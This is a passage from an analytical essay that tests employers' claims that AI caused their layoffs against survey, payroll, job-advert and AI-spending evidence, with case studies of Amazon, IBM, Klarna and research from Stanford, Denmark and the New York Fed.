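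The zero is harder to believe because New York asks about any technological innovation or automation, which should include warehouse robots, self-checkouts and ordinary office software as well as AI. Employers have been replacing workers with such things for decades. It would be odd if none of the layoffs affecting 28,300 people involved them, so at least some employers have probably read the question very narrowly or not answered it.

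### Amazon's changing account

In June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff that he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. On 28 October Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a memo titled "Staying nimble and continuing to strengthen our organizations". Its author, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said that the company needed to be leaner to make use of it. Many news reports presented the cuts as AI layoffs.

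Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the company's culture and the layers of management it had added while growing fast. Further cuts in January 2026 brought the total to about 30,000 jobs. Amazon left the automation box unchecked on its layoff notices in New York.

Jassy denied AI's role to investors, who are supposed to like hearing about it, and Amazon's notices to the New York regulator match his denial. His two statements are also compatible if we read them literally, since in June he made a forecast and in October he denied that it had already come true. Galetti's memo is the least clear of these documents, because she presented AI as a reason for reorganising without claiming that it had taken over anyone's work.

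We can't tell from the statements whether AI influenced the size of the cuts. An executive who expects to need fewer people in two years may well remove an extra layer of managers now and sincerely call the decision cultural. Amazon also had reasons to change its emphasis after coverage of the first announcement, whether or not AI contributed to the cuts. A count based on announcements would miss such a change unless the firm doing the counting revised its figures.

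Carol Tomé, chief executive of United Parcel Service (UPS), said in early 2024 that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history, according to Fortune (2024). She said salespeople could use machine learning to prepare proposals without asking pricing experts for guidance. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked AI to the layoffs on the earnings call. Tomé's example is more informative than her general claim or the spokesperson's denial because it identifies a task and the people who used to do it.

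Companies mention AI less in their annual reports than in interviews, and false statements carry more legal risk in the reports. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, analysed the reports of Fortune 500 companies. According to its summary, it linked 73% of their transformations to traditional changes such as cutting costs and simplifying the organisation. The other 27% may not all involve AI.

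### Cuts made in expectation of AI

Jassy's "not right now" suggests that it is too simple to ask whether AI caused a layoff or was merely an excuse. Some companies cut jobs because their managers expect AI to do work that it is not yet doing. We can identify these anticipatory cuts by asking whether the company would have made them without AI, and whether AI was doing the work when the employees left.

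| | AI was already doing the work | AI was not yet doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| The company would not have cut without AI | Replacement | Anticipatory cut |
| The company would have cut anyway | AI helps the company cope, but did not cause the cut | AI washing, if the company blames AI |

Anticipatory cuts, like posts left unfilled because of a forecast, are displacement without any labour-saving use of AI. The employer may be sincere, so critics are wrong to call all such layoffs AI washing. But the cuts only show what managers think AI will do, so they aren't evidence of what it can do.

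The most cited evidence that these cuts are common is a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries by Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan. *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), a press release from the advisory firm they run, the Return on AI Institute, reports that only 2% of organisations had made large cuts tied to actual AI implementation. Rumage reports that the survey also found that 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI and 29% were hiring fewer people than normal.

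The "thirty times" in the title is 60% divided by 2%, which is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2% covers only large cuts, so it excludes companies that dismissed a few people after installing AI. The 60% appears to cover cuts of any size and may include some that had not happened yet, since a passage quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* refers to "actual or planned" reductions. The three percentages add up to 91%, which suggests that respondents chose one statement each. If so, companies that had made both kinds of cut could report only one.

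Some reports have also changed the figures. Human Resources Director presents it as two separate findings that 90% of organisations reduced or froze hiring and that 60% cut staff, but the 90% looks like the sum of the 60% and the 29%. In an interview, Babson Thought & Action's *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty* describes the 2% as the share of companies announcing AI-related cuts that have the technology to replace those roles. That is a much stronger accusation than the survey result, which is a share of all organisations surveyed and concerns the size and cause of their cuts.

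The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with other surveys. About nine in ten executives on the central-bank panels said that AI had not affected employment at their firms. Chief Executive reports that 53% of companies planned to increase headcount in 2026 and only 18% planned to reduce it. Wording may explain some of the gap, because an executive who cut staff in expectation of AI could truthfully say that AI has had no effect so far. The institute also sells advice on getting value from AI, and it issued its results with Scaled Agile, a training company, so both benefit from the message that most employers are handling AI badly. I would give less weight to either percentage than to the finding that anticipatory cuts are much more common than replacement.

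A survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, gives some support to that ordering. According to Fortune (2026), Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those that had piloted AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, and they cut jobs whether or not the technology was producing returns. We would expect this if managers were cutting ahead of results or for reasons unrelated to AI, so the survey can't be used to separate anticipatory cuts from AI washing.

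Acting early can be reasonable. Under New York's 90-day rule, a company whose software goes live in June may have to give notice in March. A manager who expects a job to disappear next year has good reason not to spend six months training somebody for it. But the forecast may be wrong, and the record so far is mixed at best. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents who reported a reduction was less than half the share who had forecast one a year earlier.

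### Checks against productivity and job adverts

Oxford Economics used productivity growth to test companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, because the remaining workers would each produce more. Oxford Economics argued in a January 2026 briefing that productivity growth had generally slowed instead.

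This is a good argument against mass replacement, but it can't show whether employers' attributions are true. Suppose all 142,393 cuts in Challenger's 2026 count had already happened, and AI had taken over all the work with no loss of output. With roughly 160 million people in work, output per worker would rise by about 0.09%, too little for economists to detect in national statistics. To add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, AI would have to replace about 800,000 workers in a year.

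The claim that productivity figures prove employers wrong to blame layoffs on AI is also weaker than it was. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, describes an analysis by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimated that US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and attributed the jump to AI. He pointed out that economic output was growing strongly while officials had revised job gains down to 181,000. Output per worker can also rise for reasons other than AI, so his analysis doesn't establish that employers are right to blame it.

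Rogelberg also reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, used the government's monthly household survey to look for unusual changes in the mix of occupations and in how long people from AI-exposed jobs stay unemployed. It found no significant changes through March 2026. As with productivity, the method could detect a large shift between occupations but would probably miss 100,000 job losses spread across the country.

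Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, which collects and analyses online job adverts, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. Responding to claims that AI is replacing workers "en masse", she told *Human Resources Director* that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her statement was about the whole labour market, so it could still be true if AI had replaced a few thousand workers.

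Job adverts are more useful for testing one company at a time. If a firm dismisses 500 support agents because software now answers customers, it should not be advertising for support agents six months later, either directly or through a contractor. If it is, its explanation looks doubtful. AI may be the reason if no adverts appear, but falling sales would also stop them, so it helps to check whether similar companies without the software stopped advertising too. This test works best when the company has said which tasks the software took over. Magrini advises employers to define the problem AI should solve and measure the result against the status quo. An employer that had done so could show outsiders the measurements.

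### Cuts that AI probably did cause

None of this shows that AI attributions are generally false, and there are good reasons to think some are true. Companies are most persuasive when they name the work AI has taken over. Salesforce, a business software company, eliminated 4,000 customer-support roles in 2025 and credited its own AI agents, software that can handle a customer's request from start to finish. Current AI answers routine support questions well, and Salesforce was already using the agents when it announced the cuts. But it also sells them, which gives it a commercial reason to exaggerate.

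Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* is sceptical of many AI layoffs but accepts that AI agents are already displacing workers in the finance department of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells servers and networking equipment. AI may not account for all 2,500 jobs the company was cutting, though. Its finance chief justified the cuts more generally, as a way to become "a leaner, faster, and more competitive organization".

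Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", meaning that companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, and also some real displacement. He forecast that AI's effect on jobs would soon become obvious. His admission is more credible than his forecast because he gains when people think AI is powerful.

The timing of the evidence also helps the employers' case. Oxford Economics wrote in January 2026, Davenport and Srinivasan published in March, and the Yale data end that month. Most of the cuts that employers attribute to AI came afterwards, and AI systems improved a great deal during the year. A finding that few companies had replaced workers by early 2026 is only weak evidence about what they did in the autumn. Magrini's statement is more recent, but the labour data she relies on might not reveal changes at a few dozen large firms.

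Challenger's total of 142,393 therefore probably includes all the types in the table. Nobody has sorted the total by type, and the public statements alone don't contain enough information to do it.

### What happened after the cuts

A company's later headcount sometimes helps show whether AI replaced the workers it laid off. Forrester says that IBM laid off 8,000 workers, mostly in human resources, and replaced them with AI agents. That number looks far too high. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources employees, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. The larger figure may come from his 2023 estimate that AI could replace about 7,800 jobs over five years, in which case a forecast has been misreported as a layoff.

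Klarna is a better example of a lasting reduction. It lost 40% of its workforce during an AI-driven hiring freeze and expects to lose another third by 2030, which would leave about 40 of every 100 original jobs. The company can recruit some support staff again and still plan to be much smaller, though many people took its return to hiring as an admission that the experiment had failed. Because Klarna mostly shrank without layoffs, its reduction would barely show up in a count of announced job cuts.

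Surveys suggest that rehiring is common. *Human Resources Director* reports that, in a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds, nearly a third of employers that had laid off staff because of AI had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Counting each employer equally, at least a quarter of the roles have been refilled. In an Orgvue survey reported by *TechIntelPro*, 32% of organisations that cut staff in the hope of AI savings had since had to rehire. Of the organisations that had made layoffs, 23% had relied on broad assumptions about AI rather than an analysis of particular roles.

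Both surveys come from companies that sell services to employers planning layoffs, and the company behind the second benefits directly if employers think they need better planning. Even if the figures are accurate, rehiring doesn't show that AI played no part. Suppose a company has 500 support agents and expects a chatbot to handle 40% of enquiries, so it dismisses 200 people. The chatbot handles only 15%, so the company needs 425 agents and has to rehire 125. A survey would record that the company refilled more than half of the roles it cut, even though AI has replaced the other 75 people. All 200 were laid off because of AI, but the original announcement overstated the lasting effect nearly threefold.

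## Survey answers compared with hiring and payroll records

A company can use AI to shrink mostly without layoffs, as Klarna did. For every employer, over any period,

change in headcount = hires − voluntary leavers − layoffs.

A firm of 1,000 people that loses 120 a year to retirement and other jobs stays the same size if it replaces all of them. If it replaces only 84, because software now does some of the work, it shrinks by 36 people, or 3.6%, with no layoffs and no notice to file. If it keeps replacing 70% of the people who leave, it will be about 10% smaller after three years, and its managers can still truthfully say that they have dismissed nobody because of AI.

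UK firms that expected AI to lower their employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more of their existing staff leaving. Yotzov and colleagues asked them about this in January 2026, in a follow-up question to half the firms then answering the UK's Decision Maker Panel. The two-thirds figure is rough, because the question went to only about 330 firms, a sixth of the UK sample, and perhaps a hundred of those expected a reduction. UK firms on average expected AI to cut employment by 1.4% over three years. If the same split holds, a firm of 1,000 people would lose 14 posts, nine of them through reduced hiring.

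Executives seem to report their total headcount accurately. Yotzov and colleagues compared the UK panel's past answers on sales and employment with the same firms' published accounts, and the two agreed well. The accounts have no line for AI, so to test executives' answers about AI, researchers have to match those answers with records of what each firm did next, or compare firms and occupations that use different amounts of AI.

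### An experiment linked to job adverts

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) linked a survey of German tax advisers to records of their job adverts. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they emailed everyone on the official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, and received 1,736 usable replies. The median practice had nine employees.

Respondents first estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to four groups. One group saw only its own estimates. The other three also saw figures from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. One of these groups saw figures for the two lower-skilled occupations, one for the two higher-skilled occupations and one for all four. The institute put the share at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62%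 for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. More than 99% of respondents had underestimated the share for clerks. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

Firms were randomly assigned to see the figures or not, so later differences between the groups should come from the information rather than the kind of firm. The information raised the share of firms planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from a base of 71%, but had no detectable effect on how many people they planned to hire or dismiss over the next three years.

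Brüll and colleagues then matched the firms by name and address to Germany's largest collection of job adverts and looked for vacancies between April and August 2025. About 1.3% of firms in the control group had posted one. The estimated effect of the information was an increase of 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.50.

Employers who learned that their clerks' work could be automated became keener on AI and did not suddenly stop recruiting. That supports the usual survey answer that firms want AI for productivity. These employers also came to expect higher revenue and profits. Because the government fixes many of their fees, they would have to earn most of the extra money by serving more clients. Germany also had more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so practices had little reason to dismiss their clerks.

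Four months is too short to show much else. A practice that decides in May to buy AI may install it in the autumn, spend a year learning to trust it, and then not replace a clerk who retires in 2027. Adverts also seem to capture little of these firms' hiring. Control firms planned to hire new staff equal to 13.6% of their workforce over three years. For a nine-person practice, that is about 1.2 people, or 0.14 in four months. If firms had advertised all those jobs in this collection, about 14% of firms would have posted a vacancy in the four months, but only 1.3% did.

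The confidence interval may also be too narrow. The 1.3% in the control group is six of about 430 firms. A plain comparison of informed and uninformed firms would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it could not detect even a halving of vacancies. Brüll and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 points, apparently because they assume in their regression that the effect on adverts is proportional to what each respondent believes about automation.

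Another of their results looks more like the attrition example. Among firms that already used AI regularly, the information reduced plans both to dismiss people and to hire them. A practice that followed such plans would have fewer layoffs and fewer recruits, but its staff would see only the drop in layoffs.

### Forecasts and later reports in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. The bank's economists published the results on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The table gives the answers from service firms, with a dash where no figure was published.

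| Service firms | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past six months | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| *Of those using AI, in the past six months:* | | | |
| Laid people off because of AI | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer people because of AI | – | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more people because of AI | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| *Of those planning to use AI, in the next six months:* | | | |
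| Expected to lay people off | 12% | 13% | – |
| Expected to hire fewer | – | nearly 25% | – |
| Expected to hire more | 19% | 10–15% | – |

Firms reported far fewer layoffs than they had predicted, but the predictions and reports cover different months. In August 2024, 12% expected to lay people off in the next six months. In August 2025, 1% said they had done so in the previous six months. The next year the figures were 13% and 4%. If a firm made its predicted layoffs in November 2024 and none after that, it would have answered "no" in August 2025, and both its prediction and its answer would have been correct.

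This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For the first forecast to be accurate, 12% of firms would have had to make layoffs in one half-year and only 1% in the next, and something similar would have had to happen again a year later. Firms also overpredicted hiring, though by less. They seem to overpredict how soon AI will change their staffing, as respondents to McKinsey's surveys did, and to overpredict layoffs most.

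The percentages also understate some of the growth, because the number of firms using AI rose quickly. Multiplying each percentage by the share of firms using AI gives the result for all service firms. The share that held back hiring because of AI then rises from about 5% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share that hired more rises from about 4% to 8%. The New York Fed's economists describe these as offsetting, but both are counts of firms rather than jobs, so a bank that leaves 200 posts empty and a design studio that recruits one AI specialist would cancel out.

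In both years we have figures for, many more firms held back hiring than laid people off, as the UK executives expected. The ratio was 12 to 1 in 2025 and about 4 to 1 in 2026, though the rise in the share of firms making layoffs, from 1% to 4%, might reflect only a few firms. Some of the missing jobs were never advertised. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that an accounting firm told the St. Louis Fed that AI had raised its output capacity by 30% to 40%, reducing the need for a planned expansion. Payroll records would not show that change, because the firm's headcount could have stayed the same.

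TechInformed also reports that researchers in California who track unemployment-insurance claims found no surge from highly AI-exposed occupations through May 2026. That is reassuring about layoffs but much weaker evidence about hiring, because people usually need a recent work history to claim, and graduates who have never found a first job don't have one.

### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

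Payroll records can show that a firm shrank. To estimate how much of that AI caused, researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that over two years employment falls by 3.5% at firms that adopted AI and by 1.5% at firms that did not. The 1.5% represents whatever affected both groups, such as interest rates or weak demand. Subtracting it leaves the effect of AI:

(−3.5) − (−1.5) = −2.0 percentage points.

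If the adopters had 100,000 employees between them, AI would account for 2,000 of the 3,500 jobs they lost.

This estimate is correct only if the adopters would have shrunk by 1.5% without AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that UK firms using AI were larger, more productive and better-paying than others, so they might well have grown or shrunk at a different rate. If they would have grown by 1%, the effect of AI is 4.5 points. If they were in trouble and would have shrunk by 3%, the effect is half a point. Researchers usually check whether adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before anyone adopted AI, which helps but does not guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar.

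Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, mention several problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. One is poor measurement, since a firm with no AI contract may have staff who use free chatbots. If AI reduces employment by 2.5% wherever people use it, other causes reduce it by 1% everywhere, and a fifth of the supposed non-adopters have AI users, then employment falls by 3.5% at the adopters and by an average of 1.5% at the others. The 2-point gap between them understates the true effect of 2.5 points.

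If a firm stops hiring in the spring because it will install AI software in the autumn, a comparison that starts in the autumn misses the drop in hiring. AI may also affect the firms in the comparison group. If adopters take customers from their rivals, the rivals may shrink too, which makes the estimate of job losses too small. If the rivals hire applicants whom the adopters turned away, the estimate may be too large.

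### Young workers in US payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford compare occupations, so they don't need to know which firms use AI. Their data come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They rank occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up the tasks in each job.

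There is no sign of widespread job loss in the sample. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the two most exposed groups had in 2022, they had 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the other three. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, showed that the declines were still deepening in October 2026.

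The gap came from differences in hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in the most exposed group as in the least exposed. Very little of the gap would therefore appear in layoff notices or unemployment claims.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a classification of queries to the chatbot Claude that separates handing over a whole task from working on it with the chatbot. Young workers' employment declined most in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. This is about the closest payroll data come to separating labour-saving use from augmentation, but the classification describes how people used Claude, not why the employers in the payroll sample bought AI.

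It is less clear that AI caused the gap. The researchers present it as a description, and give several reasons for caution.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Young workers' employment growth was 17.9 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0, with a standard error of 5.7, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The original gap may partly reflect a poor market for graduates. But controlling for education could also remove some of AI's real effect, if AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach.

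The timing also complicates the AI explanation. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier relative positions. According to the dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the earlier part. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the researchers argue that interest rates do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point out that similar relative declines appeared during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed.

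A recession can produce that pattern without any firm deciding to replace young workers, because their numbers depend so heavily on hiring. Suppose the firm of 1,000 has 80 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year 20 of them turn 26, 20 leave, and the firm recruits 40 more. If it cuts hiring by 30% at every age, it recruits 28 instead, and the group shrinks from 80 to 68, or by 15%, while the whole firm shrinks by 3.6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they also find the gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

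The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that this discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. It also reports that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they are set up. Official data do show a decline, though. Meng and Chen cite work by Tucker that found a 12.4% fall for workers aged 22 to 24 within detailed industry and state groups. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that fall to monetary policy.

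Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7.4% of the Stanford sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in growth for the young workers in those two groups equals about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). US executives estimated that AI had reduced their employment by 0.09% over the past three years, a tenth of that. Even if AI caused only half of the gap, its effect would be about five times what the executives estimated.

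There are innocent explanations for the difference between the survey answers and the payroll records. Some young people who weren't hired for exposed jobs probably found less exposed ones, sometimes at the same firm, which widens the employment gap between the two kinds of job without reducing total employment. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed groups grew by about 10%, so many executives probably saw those departments expand. But an executive who looks only at the total could easily tick "no impact" while the firm hires far fewer graduates than it would have without AI.

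### Registry studies from Denmark and Norway

Denmark's registers make it easier to compare what employers say with what they do, because they connect nearly every worker to a workplace. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to chatbots. They then linked the answers to the registers. Most employers were encouraging staff to use chatbots, and many had built their own.

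Humlum and Vestergaard then compared adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the latest version of their study, estimates effects close to zero on earnings and recorded hours, for both individual workers and whole workplaces, and rules out effects larger than 2% after two years. An earlier summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same for heavy users, workplaces that invested substantially and early-career jobs. The work itself did change, as employers created tasks such as checking AI output.

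This is the strongest support in the records for executives who report no effect. It also bears on the Stanford result. Meng and Chen note that the decline among young Danish workers is not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where we would expect it if AI were the cause. However, the study ends about two years after ChatGPT's release, before the arrival of AI agents that can complete long tasks. The 2% limit also does not rule out the 1.2% fall over three years that US executives forecast.

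Norwegian researchers used a method closer to Stanford's, comparing people aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations before and after November 2022. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers Yet* (2026) reports that 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. If using AI at work were enough to displace young recruits, Norway should have been among the first places where this happened. The US gap may therefore be partly due to American conditions, or American employers may use the same tools more often to save labour.

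### Missing white-collar jobs

Axios reported in November 2026 that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and a partner organisation had estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and lists AI as a possible cause.

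The estimate of 1.5 million displaced jobs is the gap between current employment and a projection. If white-collar employment was on trend in April 2023, about 800,000 of those jobs were never created. That part of the estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. On an illustrative base of 30 million jobs, projecting growth of 1.5% a year instead of 1% adds about 1.1 million jobs to the gap after seven years.

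The trend also doesn't show why employers stopped hiring. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) gave three reasons for falling employment in finance, information and professional services: companies were correcting their overhiring during the pandemic, streamlining their operations and automating work, partly with AI. Correcting for overhiring would return employment to the trend, but would not push it 1.5 million below unless companies overcorrected or the old trend no longer applied. AI and weaker demand could therefore explain much of the gap. For comparison, the CFO Survey's executives expected AI to remove about 502,000 jobs in 2026.

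### What a null result rules out

Several studies of the whole US workforce have found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. These are null results, meaning estimates that researchers can't distinguish from zero. They don't confirm the claims of the executives who say that AI has had no impact, because a null result can come from imprecise data as well as from a real absence of effect.

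Meng and Chen test how large an effect the data could hide. US workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported savings equal to 1.4% to 2.2% of all hours. Each hour of AI use therefore saved roughly 0.35 of an hour. Meng and Chen imagine the extreme case, which they call full conversion, in which employers turn every saved hour into lower employment. They write the relationship for an occupation as

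Δ ln *L* = −*q* × (share of work time done with AI),

where *L* is employment and *q* is the strength of the response. Under full conversion *q* is about 0.36. In an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI, employment would fall by about 3.5%.

They then re-estimated two published comparisons using the government's monthly household survey and calculated the largest *q* that each confidence interval allows. The limit was 0.39 for the Yale Budget Lab's comparison and 0.45 for Chandar's.

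| Comparison | Largest response the data allow | Response if all saved time became lost jobs | Does the null result exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab method | 0.39 | 0.36 | No |
| Chandar's method | 0.45 | 0.35 | No |

The data are compatible with no displacement, and also with employers turning all the time that AI saves into fewer jobs. The comparison assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure. If they rose only a little over 10% more steeply, the data would rule out the second possibility. Meng and Chen also chose some details of the analysis after seeing the results, and they assume that every occupation responds equally strongly.

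Full conversion across the whole economy would mean 1.4% to 2.2% fewer jobs, or 2.2 to 3.5 million out of about 160 million. The executives' answer of −0.09% implies about 140,000 fewer jobs. The null results are compatible with both estimates, so they provide little independent support for the executives' answer. The records don't contradict the surveys overall, but they may for young workers in exposed jobs.

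In a third comparison, which uses official statistics on employment by occupation, Meng and Chen calculate that the standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% for the result to rule out full conversion. Doing that through sample size alone would take roughly four to eight times as much data.

Wider use of AI would make the same surveys more informative. If the share of work done with AI doubled and the employment comparison still gave the same interval around zero, the 0.39 limit would halve to about 0.2, well below full conversion. A finding of no clear effect would then be much better evidence that employers were using the saved time for something other than cutting jobs.

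## Survey answers compared with spending on AI

Payroll data can't yet show whether employers turn the time that AI saves into fewer jobs. Another possible check on a company's stated motive is its spending, since a firm that expects AI to take over a department's work should be willing to pay a lot for it. But most firms pay so little for AI that the purchase would pay off under almost any motive. Spending is more informative when a firm has bought nothing or spends more than it could ever save on wages.

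### What firms plan to spend

In late 2025 the median small firm in the CFO Survey planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm planned to spend $300,000. The median per employee was $357 at small firms and $258 at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". A few firms spend far more than the rest, so the average for the whole sample was $8.3 million, while the median was $35,000.

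The dollar medians are approximate. They match the midpoints of two of the bands in which Baslandze and colleagues report the answers, $5,001 to $20,000 and $100,001 to $500,000. The median large firm may therefore plan to spend as little as about $100,000 or as much as $500,000, rather than $300,000. The per-employee figures are probably just as approximate.

In a follow-up survey in early 2026, 183 of the CFOs described how they would divide their AI spending. Large firms expected to put 54% into subscriptions, services and training, 31% into developing their own systems and 13% into hardware. For small firms the shares were 65%, 24% and 7%. Accountants generally treat a subscription as a running cost, so most of this money never appears as capital expenditure. At about two-thirds of large firms, planned AI spending was less than one cent for every dollar of capital expenditure. An investor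 could find no sign of AI in such a firm's accounts even if every employee used it.

The categories are also too broad to separate motives. Software that helps a lawyer draft letters and a service that answers customers' calls without staff both count as subscriptions and services. Some buyers may not have a settled motive. Ngo and Waddell (2026) write in *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* that many firms have been paying for subscriptions or training to work out how best to use AI.

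### How few posts pay for the software

If a firm spends *s* on AI per employee each year, and a post costs it *w* a year in wages, taxes and benefits, the share of posts it must remove to recover the money is

*f* = *s*/*w*.

At the median large firm's AI spending of $258 per employee, a firm of 1,000 people would spend $258,000. If each post costs $100,000, the firm would recover this by not replacing two or three people who leave, or about 0.26% of its staff. CFOs of large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, which would save $700 per employee at the same cost per post, nearly three times the median spending. A firm with a small AI budget could therefore still be aiming to save labour.

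If an employee costs $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work, $258 buys about five hours of that employee's time, or six minutes a week over a year. A firm whose staff each save six minutes a week and use the time well has also recovered its money, without reducing its staff.

The full cost includes the invoice and the paid time staff spend learning the tools and checking the output. If it were four times the invoice, the break-even share would be about 1%, and the 0.7% reduction would no longer cover the cost.

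In a second survey, in March 2026, the Atlanta Fed asked the executives on its panel about spending on software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support for AI. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of $2,068 per employee for 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. The averages are weighted by employment, with extreme answers capped.

| Firms | AI spending per employee, 2026 | Posts to remove to break even, at $100,000 each |
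|---|---|---|
| Median large firm, CFO Survey | $258 | 0.26% |
| Median small firm, CFO Survey | $357 | 0.36% |
| More than half of the Atlanta Fed panel | $200 or less | 0.2% or less |
| Atlanta Fed panel, average | $2,068 | 2.1% |
| Atlanta Fed panel, top tenth | $2,800 or more | 2.8% or more |
| Professional and business services, average | $3,470 | 3.5% |

When firms spend heavily on AI, the amounts give some evidence of their motives. Firms in professional and business services expected AI to reduce their hiring of workers without degrees by 1.8% over the following year. Even if they cut their whole workforce by that much, they would recover only about half of what they planned to spend. The wording of the question suggests that the answers refer to the number of new recruits, in which case the saving would be much smaller. These firms must expect AI to bring other benefits, such as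 more or better work for clients, or larger staff savings later. However, the comparison uses averages, which could hide a firm planning deep cuts among many planning none.

### Spending matched to staff numbers

Among CFO Survey firms with some AI spending in 2025, those that spent ten times as much as others in the same sector expected the clerical share of their workforce to fall by about 0.6 percentage points more in 2026. The comparison does not adjust for firm size, and large firms both spend more in total and expect steeper clerical losses. When Baslandze and colleagues weighted the sample to match the economy, they found that the link between AI spending and the expected 2026 decline was no longer distinguishable from zero.

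Payment records show a different pattern from the survey answers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI purchases by 21,559 US customers of Ramp, a payments company, to staff records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The paper counted a firm as an adopter once it had paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row, and ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those months. Over the two years after adoption, the top third had about 10% more employees than similar firms that had not yet adopted. Their entry-level staff grew by 12%. Lighter spenders showed no detectable change.

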